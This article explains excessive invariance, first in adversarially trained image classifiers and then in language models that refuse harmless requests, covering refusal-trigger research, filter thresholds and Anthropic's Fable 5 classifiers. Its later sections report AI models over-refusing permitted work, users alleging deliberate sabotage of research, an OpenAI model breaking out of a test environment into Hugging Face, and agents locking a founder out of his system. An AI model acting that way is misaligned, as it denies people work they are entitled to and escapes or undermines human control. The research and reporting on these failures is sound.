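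Tests on 21 real language models of up to 7 billion parameters gave weaker support. The researchers mislabelled some of the examples in the prompt and measured how many wrong labels each model could tolerate. Models that couldn't learn the task from correct examples tolerated almost none, whatever their size. Among the more capable models, larger ones generally tolerated more, but one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. The exact figures are hard to interpret because the paper reports tolerances of up to 60 per cent wrong labels but describes tests only up to 50 per cent. A model that still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong must be relying on something other than the examples.

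Even in the simplified model, the square-root rule holds only up to a point, because greater capacity shrinks only the first term of the bound. The second term grows with the square of the shift and depends on the number of examples. Beyond that point, a larger model raises the guaranteed tolerance only if its prompts also contain more examples.

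## How models trained to ignore small changes come to ignore changes that matter

A larger model, or one trained for longer, can withstand larger changes to its input, but this is an improvement only if those changes leave the right answer the same. If someone alters 20 pixels of a handwritten 3, the model should still answer 3 as long as the digit looks like a 3. If the alteration turns the digit into a 5, a model that still answers 3 has a fault called excessive invariance. Adversarial training can cause this fault because it assumes that every alteration within a set size limit leaves the right answer unchanged.

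### The smallest change that alters the right answer

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the point at which this assumption fails. Let *O*(*x*) be the label that people would give to an image *x*, or ⊥ if they couldn't label it at all. For an image with the label *y*,

$$\varepsilon^{*}(x)=\min\big\{\|\Delta\|:\;O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}.$$

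ε\*(*x*) is the size of the smallest change Δ that makes the image recognisably a member of another class. Suppose changing each pixel of a particular 3 by at most 0.3, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, can turn it into a 5. A model that labels the 3 correctly and keeps that answer under every change up to ε = 0.4 must also label the 5 as a 3. Better training can't prevent this error, because the model can't both keep its answer and label the 5 correctly.

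With ε = 0.2, the training doesn't force this error, but the model may be too sensitive. If a scanner brightens the background of the same image by 0.35, people still see a 3, but the model may get it wrong because its training didn't cover a change that large. Covering it would take an ε of at least 0.35, which would also cover the change that turns the image into a 5. This conflict arises whenever some harmless change is larger than some meaningful one, and such cases are easy to construct with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same total size as that change to the original photograph, where it was practically invisible.

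A model's safety margin therefore has an upper limit, which differs between inputs. If the intended use requires withstanding changes of 0.1, the safety factor for the image of a 3 in this example must stay below 3. Another image of a 3, which turns into a different digit only after a change of 0.45, could have a factor of nearly 4.5. A developer who sets one ε for the whole collection either exceeds the limit for the first image or gives the second less protection than it could have. A warehouse beam has no such limit, because it is never a mistake for a beam to hold a heavier load.

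### An experiment with altered digits

To test whether real models go past this limit, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models could withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program tried small shifts and rotations to find the closest training image of a different digit. It then altered the test digit to resemble that image as much as a cap on changes allowed. One cap restricted the number of altered pixels, and two others let the program change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

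Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of people chose the same new digit. The last two columns of the table show how often two models agreed with people on the digits that had changed. The hardened model was adversarially trained at ε = 0.3.

| Alteration | Changed people's answer | Undefended model agreed | Hardened model agreed |
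|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The undefended model also did badly on two of the sets, so these are difficult images, and the samples are small (21 digits in the second row). But all five hardened models did worse than the undefended one on every set. In a series of models trained with ε between 0 and 0.4, agreement with people fell as ε rose, and the decline began below 0.1.

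The harm also extended to larger changes than the protection usually does. A model trained at one ε usually has little resistance to ordinary attacks of a larger size, but a model trained at 0.2 was worse than the undefended one at detecting meaningful changes of 0.3 and more. Keeping ε below ε\*(*x*) removes the forced error, but evidently doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will change when the right answer does.

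One model had a certificate, a mathematical proof that for 87 per cent of the test digits it would keep the correct answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people on only 60 or 63 per cent (the paper gives both figures). On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the answer stays the same, and for most of these digits the answer should have changed.

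The 12 per cent figure mostly reflects how skilfully a researcher redrew the digits, and isn't an estimate of the model's accuracy in use. People changed their answer on 37 per cent of the automatic examples and 88 per cent of the handmade ones, and the model's answers differed from theirs in nearly the same proportions.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) found a smaller effect in the same direction in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They trained an ordinary model and a hardened one, then tested both on 100 digits that Tramèr's team had altered by hand. The ordinary model matched people's labels on 80 per cent of the digits and the hardened model on 58 per cent.

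### Why test accuracy does not reveal the fault

Every model in the Tramèr experiment classified 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to "overly robust features", which predict the label well within a dataset and survive large alterations, but aren't what the label depends on. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. In handwriting generally, this count is a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST, where every digit is centred and straightened, it is a fairly good clue, and remains one even when every pixel is changed by up to 0.4.

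They also describe a mathematical case, simplified here. Each input has a true feature, +0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the correct label, and an incidental feature, +1 or −1. In the world at large, the incidental feature's sign matches the label 50.5 per cent of the time, so it is nearly useless. But the people who assembled the collection left out unusual examples, so there the signs match 99 per cent of the time.

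An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the true feature but not the incidental one. A model that uses only the incidental feature has ordinary and robust accuracy of 99 per cent, while a model that uses the true feature fails under attack. Adversarial training at this ε therefore favours the model that uses the incidental feature. If somebody moves only the true feature, from +0.5 to −0.5, the input belongs to the other class, but that model still predicts the old class.

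Held-back data from the same collection can't expose this fault, just as it couldn't expose the Covid models' shortcut. Robust accuracy can't either, because it counts the original answer as correct even when the change to the input should have changed the answer.

In the earlier X-ray example, the feature that was hardest to alter was a real sign of disease, but here the hardest feature to alter has almost nothing to do with the right answer. Adversarial training can't distinguish the two situations because it selects features by how hard they are to alter and how well they predict the labels in the collection.

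Networks can be excessively invariant even without robustness training. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that discards no information, so that they could run it backwards from its final numbers to an image. Only 1,000 of those numbers determine the class. They combined these 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They also found images with this effect for a conventional network by searching for them.

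"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes this insensitivity to the usual training loss, which rewards a model for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. The paper's remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the outputs the main network doesn't use to determine the class, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail. This forces the evidence into the outputs that do determine the class.

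Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that hardening a model against small changes makes it more likely to ignore changes that matter. An extreme example is a defence that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Rounding erases most small alterations, but if the strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 1 are fainter than the threshold, it also makes the two images identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

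### Measuring robustness past the point of change

The digit experiments needed people to say when the right answer had changed. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) used a calculation instead. The models were graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. Such a model might predict the subject of a scientific paper from its text and citations. An attacker can add or remove links, but nobody can tell by looking whether a paper still belongs to biology after three of its links change.

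The researchers generated artificial graphs of 1,000 items in two classes, using a random process with known probabilities. Items of the same class were about four times as likely to be linked as items of different classes. Because the researchers knew the probabilities, they could calculate the most likely class of any item before and after an attack. In one typical setting, adding one link changed the most likely class of 9 per cent of items, and adding three changed it for 47 per cent. Researchers had routinely treated changes of this size as harmless.

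Next they measured "over-robustness", the share of a model's robustness that lies beyond the point where the right answer changes:

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

*R*(*f*) is the number of link changes that model *f* withstands, relative to the number of links an item has. *R*(*f*, *g*) counts only the changes that do not alter the most likely class, as calculated by the reference classifier *g*. If a model keeps its answer through 10 changes on average, but the right answer changes after 7, its over-robustness is 30 per cent.

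A common type of graph network scored 30.3 per cent for over-robustness in one setting. Combining it with label propagation, which also uses the known labels of neighbouring items, reduced this to 20.9 per cent without reducing accuracy. The score also depends on the attack, and the same network scored 11.4 per cent under a stronger one, which fools the model after fewer changes. A weak attack can make a model look robust when much of its measured robustness is a failure to respond to changes that matter.

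On a real citation network, half of the papers with only one link kept their predicted class after more than 10 changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness there too, but they can't calculate the right answer for real papers.

They also proved that accuracy and robustness needn't conflict when a model classifies a newly added item, as long as robustness is required only where the right answer stays the same. This is partly true by definition, because the proof treats the best possible classifier's answers as the truth, so that classifier can't be wrong about an altered graph. The proof doesn't show whether training can find such a classifier.

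### Whether handwritten digits are a special case

The digit results involve changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel, whereas developers usually harden models for photographs against changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Even changes within this limit can alter what a photograph shows, as they did for the CIFAR-10 images described in the previous section. The problem is more common with larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and defences that aim to resist changes of 32/255. A safety factor of about 3 over the usual 8/255 would already be too high for many of these images.

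Larger photographs seem to leave more room to train models to ignore small changes before they ignore ones that matter. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used hardened networks to find changes of size 30, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, after which about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original category. Changes found with ordinary networks had little effect on people. A size of 30 is well below the usual distance between two photographs, so ε\*(*x*) is smaller than a comparison of photographs would suggest. But the hardened networks were trained at a size of only 3, so the result doesn't show that their training had gone too far.

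Some evidence even suggests that hardening helps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but an undefended network's "cat" set varied in about 3,060 and included images that look like pure noise. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets that varied in fewer independent ways. Hardened networks therefore seem to classify less noise as cats, although even the most robust still accept far more images than people would.

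This is compatible with the digit experiments, because Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and allowed changes of any size, while Tramèr and colleagues altered real digits within a limit. A model can reject more noise and still label a 3 as a "3" after it has been redrawn into a different digit.

How large the margin can be also depends on the task. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models restricted to features an attacker could alter with a perturbation of at most 4/255 still classified biomedical images well above chance. Hardened models were less accurate than ordinary ones, and their accuracy was slightly lower still at 8/255. Fine detail that hardly matters in a picture of a horse may matter for a diagnosis, so a hospital shouldn't simply adopt an ε that worked for animal photographs.

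The objection is right that the 12 per cent figure doesn't imply anything comparable for a photograph classifier trained for robustness at 8/255, because it comes from digits that someone redrew under a very generous limit. But on any task, a model that is robust past ε\*(*x*) must make errors, by the definition of ε\*(*x*). Developers will run into such errors more often if they make photograph models much more robust.

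### Remedies and their tests

One remedy is data augmentation, or adding altered copies of the training data. Developers who know that position and angle don't matter can shift and rotate the training images, which makes clues that work only on centred digits less useful. Tramèr and colleagues combined small shifts and rotations with adversarial training. Their models agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at a large ε still did worse than an undefended model.

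Rauter and colleagues instead added digits whose meaning had changed. Labels from the program that made the digits proved unreliable, and training an ordinary model on them cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9 to 7.9 per cent. With labels from ten people, training on both kinds of altered digit at once gave a compromise:

| Training | Right when the digit is unchanged in meaning | Right when the digit has become another |
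|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 89% | 58% |
| Both kinds at once | 79% | 71% |

The combined model is the best of the three only when between 43 and 90 per cent of the altered inputs have changed in meaning. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of alteration to expect, as well as how often.

Another proposal is to set ε separately for each input. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes one such method, max-margin adversarial training, which chooses ε for each example to maximise the example's distance from the model's decision boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports that this method had 85.5 per cent ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 37.2 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 82.6 and 51.0 per cent for the paper's own best method. Max-margin training also uses the wrong boundary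 for this purpose, because the distance at which the model changes its answer can be very different from ε\*(*x*), the distance at which people change theirs.

Wang and Liu's own method keeps ε fixed and changes how the model learns to respond to alterations within that limit. They found that a hardened model's internal scores had moved less on the attacked images it got wrong than on those it got right, and concluded that training had pushed the model to treat the alterations as noise. They added a penalty that makes the scores change in proportion to the alteration, so that an image halfway between the original and the attacked version gets scores halfway between theirs. Adding this penalty to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent and robust accuracy from 46.7 to 48.0 per cent. Both accuracy figures are based on the original labels,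 so they don't measure whether the model became better at noticing meaningful changes.

A more direct approach is to replace pixel distance with a measure based on meaning. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far an alteration moves an image towards examples of other classes. If *u* is the direction from image *x* to an example *x̃* of another class, the threat from an alteration δ is

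$$\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|}.$$

Suppose the example is 20 units away. An alteration that moves the image 5 units towards the example scores 0.5, and one that moves the image halfway scores 1. A blur can change the pixels greatly and still score close to 0 if it doesn't move the image towards another class.

The tests used ImageNet images with 30 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, at five levels of severity. With a suitable threshold, the measure accepted most of the damage and rejected changes that turned an image into one of a different class. Pixel distance couldn't separate the two. A learned measure of visual similarity could, but attackers can fool such measures too. The new measure may miss a change towards something that isn't in the training images, because it derives its directions from those images.

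*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to certificates. In the standard method, a program classifies many noisy copies of an image, takes the most common answer, and uses the size of the majority to calculate how much the image can change without altering that answer. Niazi and colleagues instead add noise mainly in the directions in which the 500 most similar training images differ from one another. They tested this on detecting smiles in 100 photographs of faces. At a noise level of 0.5, 92 per cent of the photographs had a correct and certified answer, compared with 45 per cent for standard noise. The same level means different amounts of noise in the two methods, which may explain part of the gap.

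A more serious difficulty is that the method's certificate can extend furthest in a direction that changes the right answer, because similar faces differ partly in whether they are smiling and the method doesn't select neighbours by label. The paper gives the example of a lesion on an X-ray becoming slightly larger or smaller. An answer that stays the same despite this change is useful for detecting the lesion but harmful for judging whether it has grown.

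Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a measure of distance that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the original task perfectly. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any new image without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Developers can still use their knowledge of a particular task. *SeFaR* (2026), a testing framework, lets experts list the meaningful features that may vary, and checks whether the model's output still meets a stated requirement when those features change.

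## How hardened language models come to refuse harmless requests

A chatbot that won't explain how to break into a filing cabinet should still explain how to get documents out of one with permission. Refusing harmless requests like the second is called over-refusal. It is a form of excessive invariance, because the response stays the same when it should change. Developers can cause it by training a model to refuse harmful requests, or by adding a separate filter that blocks requests before the model answers them.

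### What a model learns from examples of refusal

Developers usually teach refusal by example. They collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and train the model on the pairs. They also mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\ell\big(x_h^{i},\,y_r^{i}\big)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j}\ell\big(x_b^{j},\,y_a^{j}\big).$$

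Here *x*<sub>h</sub> is a harmful request and *y*<sub>r</sub> its refusal, *x*<sub>b</sub> is a harmless request and *y*<sub>a</sub> its helpful answer, and ℓ is the penalty for responding differently from the example. The weight α sets how much the refusals count. With α = 1, the model trains on refusals alone.

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. In one example from the paper, a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pretend to be satisfied customers. Only the pretence is objectionable, but the request also includes the phrase "Can you help me" and mentions a video and a product to promote. The loss doesn't identify which part called for the refusal, so the model can learn to associate refusal with every part of the request. Xue and colleagues call the harmless cues "refusal triggers".

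To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from training requests and keep everything else. A request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one to retrieve documents from a cabinet "legally and securely". They then reworded the cleaned requests to be less and less like the originals, and the last version of this one asked how to obtain documents safely from an office. They trained a version of Llama 3 that had already been altered to refuse very little, so nearly all its later refusals came from the new training.

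| Harmless requests refused | Before training | After training with α = 0.2 | After training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 4% | 71% | 100% |
| Most distant rewording | 2% | 45% | 96% |

The result in the last column is expected, because that model was trained only on refusals. At α = 0.2, however, the model still refused most of the cleaned requests, even though helpful answers had four times the weight of refusals. It refused fewer requests as their wording became less like the training examples, which is consistent with its having learned cues from them. In a similar test on Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered.

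This explains why adding ordinary harmless examples helps so little. A request for a recipe or a holiday plan is so unlike a request for help robbing an office that the model can answer one and refuse the other without learning where the boundary between harmless and harmful lies. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 everyday examples with 248 made from the cleaned requests, each paired with a helpful answer. The table shows the results for the same Llama 3 model.

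| Test | Original model | Refusals plus everyday examples | Refusals plus cleaned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful, refused | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A model that refuses 96 per cent of school maths problems has clearly learned something other than how to recognise harm. The cleaned requests largely repaired this, although a refusal rate of 59 per cent is still high. The paper claims that the new method brings refusals below the original model's level, but they stayed above that level in 16 of its 20 comparisons. The refusal counts also depend on stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an evasion in other words would have counted as an answer.

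The researchers could also adjust the balance by changing how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. With looser rewordings, the share of harmful requests that got through fell from 8 to 3.5 per cent, but refusals on a set of everyday questions rose from 21 to 55 per cent. Moving from these to the loosest rewordings raised refusals to 60 per cent and also let slightly more harmful requests through.

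### Similar protection, different refusal rates

If refusals spread through cues in the training requests, a defence that uses no such requests might cause fewer refusals. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared a defence that uses them with one that doesn't. Both use latent adversarial training, which applies adversarial training inside the network. While the model processes a text, a program alters the model's internal numbers to make the wrong response as likely as possible, and the model learns to give the right response anyway.

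The standard version trains the model on 4,947 harmful requests paired with refusals. The proposed version replaces the requests with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", and teaches the model to disagree with them. Both versions cut the success of attacks on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to similarly low levels.

A low attack success rate could mean that the model had become better at recognising harmful requests, or just more likely to refuse anything delicate. To find out which, Merzouk and colleagues gave it 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, on subjects such as chemistry, medicine, computer security and crime fiction. Another language model classified the responses, counting those that declined the request but offered something else as refusals. The original model refused 53 per cent of the prompts, compared with 66 per cent with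 the personality statements and 99 per cent with the standard defence.

The test uses prompts that widely used models tend to refuse, so the original rate of 53 per cent doesn't mean that the model refuses half of the harmless requests it gets from users. The increases are more informative. For about the same protection, one defence added 13 percentage points to the refusal rate and the other added 46.

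Ordinary tests of ability wouldn't have shown this. The researchers stopped both kinds of training before scores on general knowledge and arithmetic dropped noticeably. Those tests contain nothing sensitive, so a model can refuse every awkward medical question without lowering its score. A developer who tested only general ability and resistance to attacks would have concluded that both models were safe and capable.

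The result fits the refusal-trigger account, since the personality statements contain no requests whose wording the model could learn to refuse. It doesn't prove that account, because the two defences also differ in amount of data and length of training. The refusal comparison covers only one fairly small model, and the researchers who ran it had invented one of the two methods.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit that Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) published in May, covers many more models. It measures how often each of 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts, and how often each gave harmful answers to toxic ones. Two of the 21 also judged the answers. The table shows results for five of the models on one of the four prompt sets.

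| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it helped with harmful ones was −0.03, so one rate was almost no use for predicting the other. Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, and Qwen did well on both. With only 21 models, though, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41.

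Reducing refusals may still make some models less safe. The audit compares models from different developers, some of whom evidently trained theirs better than others. The developers of Airavata could probably improve both rates at once. A developer who has already removed the needless refusals may have to choose between fewer refusals and fewer harmful answers, as Xue and colleagues found when they varied the harmless examples. Many of the audited models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the two judges often disagreed about which answers were harmful, though much less about refusals.

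Some refusals seem to be triggered by cues such as a group's name. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory. The later Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. Attacks on a group often contain its name, but so do most ordinary things its members write about themselves. Such caution also doesn't protect every group equally. Airavata gave harmful answers to 9 per cent of prompts that attacked people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the audit.

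### Separate filters and rare requests

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter is usually a classifier, a second model that scores each request and flags it if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Changing the threshold takes only a moment, unlike retraining a model, but even a setting that sounds accurate can produce a very large number of false alarms.

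Suppose a company's filter screens 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At a high threshold, the filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 per cent and flags 2 per cent.

| | High threshold | Low threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 99 | 4 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 50,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
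| False alarms per catch | 526 | 2,020 | 37,500 |

Even at the high threshold, only about one flagged request in 500 is harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of harmless requests produces many false alarms. Employees checking the flags by hand would find that almost every one was a mistake and might start to approve everything, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

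The low threshold's average of 2,020 false alarms per catch makes it look better than it is. The higher threshold already catches 95 requests with 50,000 false alarms. The company is deciding whether to accept another 150,000 false alarms to catch four more requests, or 37,500 for each.

The break-even condition for hardened models applies here too. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the average harm from a missed one and *c* the average cost of a false alarm, a stricter setting that raises the catch rate by Δ*T* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*F* pays when

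$$\frac{H}{c}>\frac{1-h}{h}\cdot\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta T}.$$

In the example, the right side is 99,999 × 0.015/0.04, or about 37,500. If a false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of time, each missed request has to do more than $37,500 of harm on average. That is absurd for requests to write insulting poems, but it could well be true for requests that help someone break into a company's computers, if enough of the people asking would then do it. If only one missed request in 1,000 leads to a break-in that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the break-in has to cost more than $37.5 million.

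The threshold also depends on how common harmful requests are. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, the same change of setting would catch 400 more harmful requests, with only about 375 false alarms for each. A strict filter may therefore be worthwhile only for a service that attracts many attackers. Most companies will know *h* only roughly, because they can't count the harmful requests their filters miss.

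Besides adjusting the threshold, a company can make each false alarm less harmful, for example by passing flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It can also check flagged requests a second time. Suppose the filter with the low threshold passes everything it flags to a larger classifier, which confirms 98 per cent of the harmful requests and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones. The company then catches 97 harmful requests with 2,000 false alarms, fewer than at either original setting. This works only if the larger classifier can catch the smaller one's mistakes, so the second check adds little if both respond to the same misleading words.

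Checking twice also takes less computing than running the larger classifier on every request. Suppose the small classifier uses 1 unit of computing per request and the large one uses 100. Running the large classifier on all 10 million requests takes 1 billion units. Running the small one on every request and the large one only on the 200,000 flagged requests takes about 30 million.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters of this kind, trained on artificial examples that the company generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it, but it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing to run. A later version let through 4.4 per cent of 10,000 artificial attack prompts, compared with 86 per cent for the unprotected model. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by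 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a first check that uses little computing and escalates only suspicious exchanges. Anthropic reports that the new system refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and uses a fortieth of the computing needed to apply a single large classifier to every exchange. In 10 million ordinary requests, it would refuse about 5,000, while its predecessor would add about 38,000 refusals. These papers measure catch rates on attacks that testers or programs produced, so the rates for real attackers may differ.

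### The Claude Fable 5 filters

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms than that when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5 and had the same underlying model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two differed in their safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screened each prompt for subjects including cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged prompts went to the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers also looked for work on building advanced AI, customers could choose a refusal instead of the handover, and users saw a message when the older model was answering.

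In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had made generally available, and that people could misuse it to do serious damage, for example in cybersecurity. To release it "both safely and quickly", the company had tuned the safeguards conservatively. It acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests and said they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average.

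This threshold is a safety margin. It protects the company in case the company has misjudged what people will ask a new model or how much harm the answers could do, and it can be relaxed later. Users are worse off in the meantime, although those who get an adequate answer from Opus 4.8 lose much less than they would from a refusal.

The figure of 5 per cent is the share of sessions in which the filter triggered, including those in which it was right, not the rate of false alarms per request. If every session contained 20 harmless requests and the filter independently flagged each with a probability of 0.25 per cent, it would trigger in 4.9 per cent of sessions. So the false-alarm rate per request may have been much closer to those of the Constitutional Classifiers than 5 per cent is.

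An average can also hide large differences between users. If 4 per cent of users worked in computer security and the filter triggered in all their sessions, but in only 1 per cent of everyone else's, the average would still be under 5 per cent. Something similar happened to people who tested the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives a fallback rate of 100 per cent on the ProgramBench benchmark. Several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. A strict filter can therefore make it harder for outsiders to check a model.

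Anthropic later withdrew the model temporarily. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, a summary on a news site, links the suspension to US export controls and describes tighter filters for coding and cybersecurity when the model returned. It also reports a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June, with the largest losses in tasks that involve monitoring running software. The fallback could explain such a drop, since legitimate debugging can trigger it, but a benchmark score alone can't confirm the cause.

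Anthropic loosened its approach somewhat with Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, exchanges that look like cybersecurity risks still go to Opus 4.8, but less often than with Fable 5. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious for a further check, much like the two-stage filter in the example. The company also kept cybersecurity tasks out of the model's training to reduce the dangerous skills that would need guarding.

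Limiting skills in this way has its own drawback, because users can't see it. In November, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, quotes one who said that the models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, such as writing low-level code for AI chips. The accusations rest on individual users' experience, and a model that is bad at a task can look much like one that is deliberately doing it badly. When a message says that another model has taken over, users at least know what happened.

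### Blocked during an attack

A wrongful refusal is a nuisance for most people, but it can be much worse for someone defending a computer network. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, describes models that refuse to untangle disguised malware code or explain how an attack works. Defenders need this help, but the filter blocks it because attackers want it too. The analyst then has to do the work by hand while the intruder is still in the system.

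Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, but the model refused. The company had to switch to a model with openly available weights, which delayed its response. Bianco doesn't say how long the delay was or what harm it caused. Most victims would also lack Hugging Face's advantage of hosting such models as its business.

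Cases like this change the calculation for a filter because *c* is an average over people who lose very different amounts. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 150,000 extra false alarms in the earlier example, or 1,500, hit defenders in the middle of an attack and cost $5,000 each in delay, while the rest still cost a dollar each. The total cost rises from $150,000 to about $7.6 million, nearly all of it from those 1,500 false alarms. Each of the four extra catches now has to prevent $1.9 million of harm instead of $37,500.

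One per cent may even be too low for a cybersecurity filter, because its false alarms are concentrated among people who write about intrusions, passwords and malicious code, many of whom are defenders. Refusal training has the same bias. Xue and colleagues point out that "inject", "drop" and "execute" are warning signs in one context and routine database vocabulary in another.

Bianco goes further and argues that attackers escape the penalty because they can choose models that refuse less. If so, blocking a harmful request also does less good, since the person who made it may get similar help elsewhere. Bianco thinks open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that once justified putting up with strict filters. But a filter can still do good if the alternative is weaker, or if finding it takes an unskilled attacker time and effort. How much good depends on the remaining gap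 in the particular skill, which Bianco doesn't measure. More practically, Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to plan for refusals in advance.

### The agents that locked out a user

A refusal normally leaves things as they were, but in November 2026, AI agents at a startup locked one of its founders out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). Another founder, who posts as simeon_c, had already written about the incident. simeon_c's follow-up, *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (2026), blamed it on safeguards against misuse.

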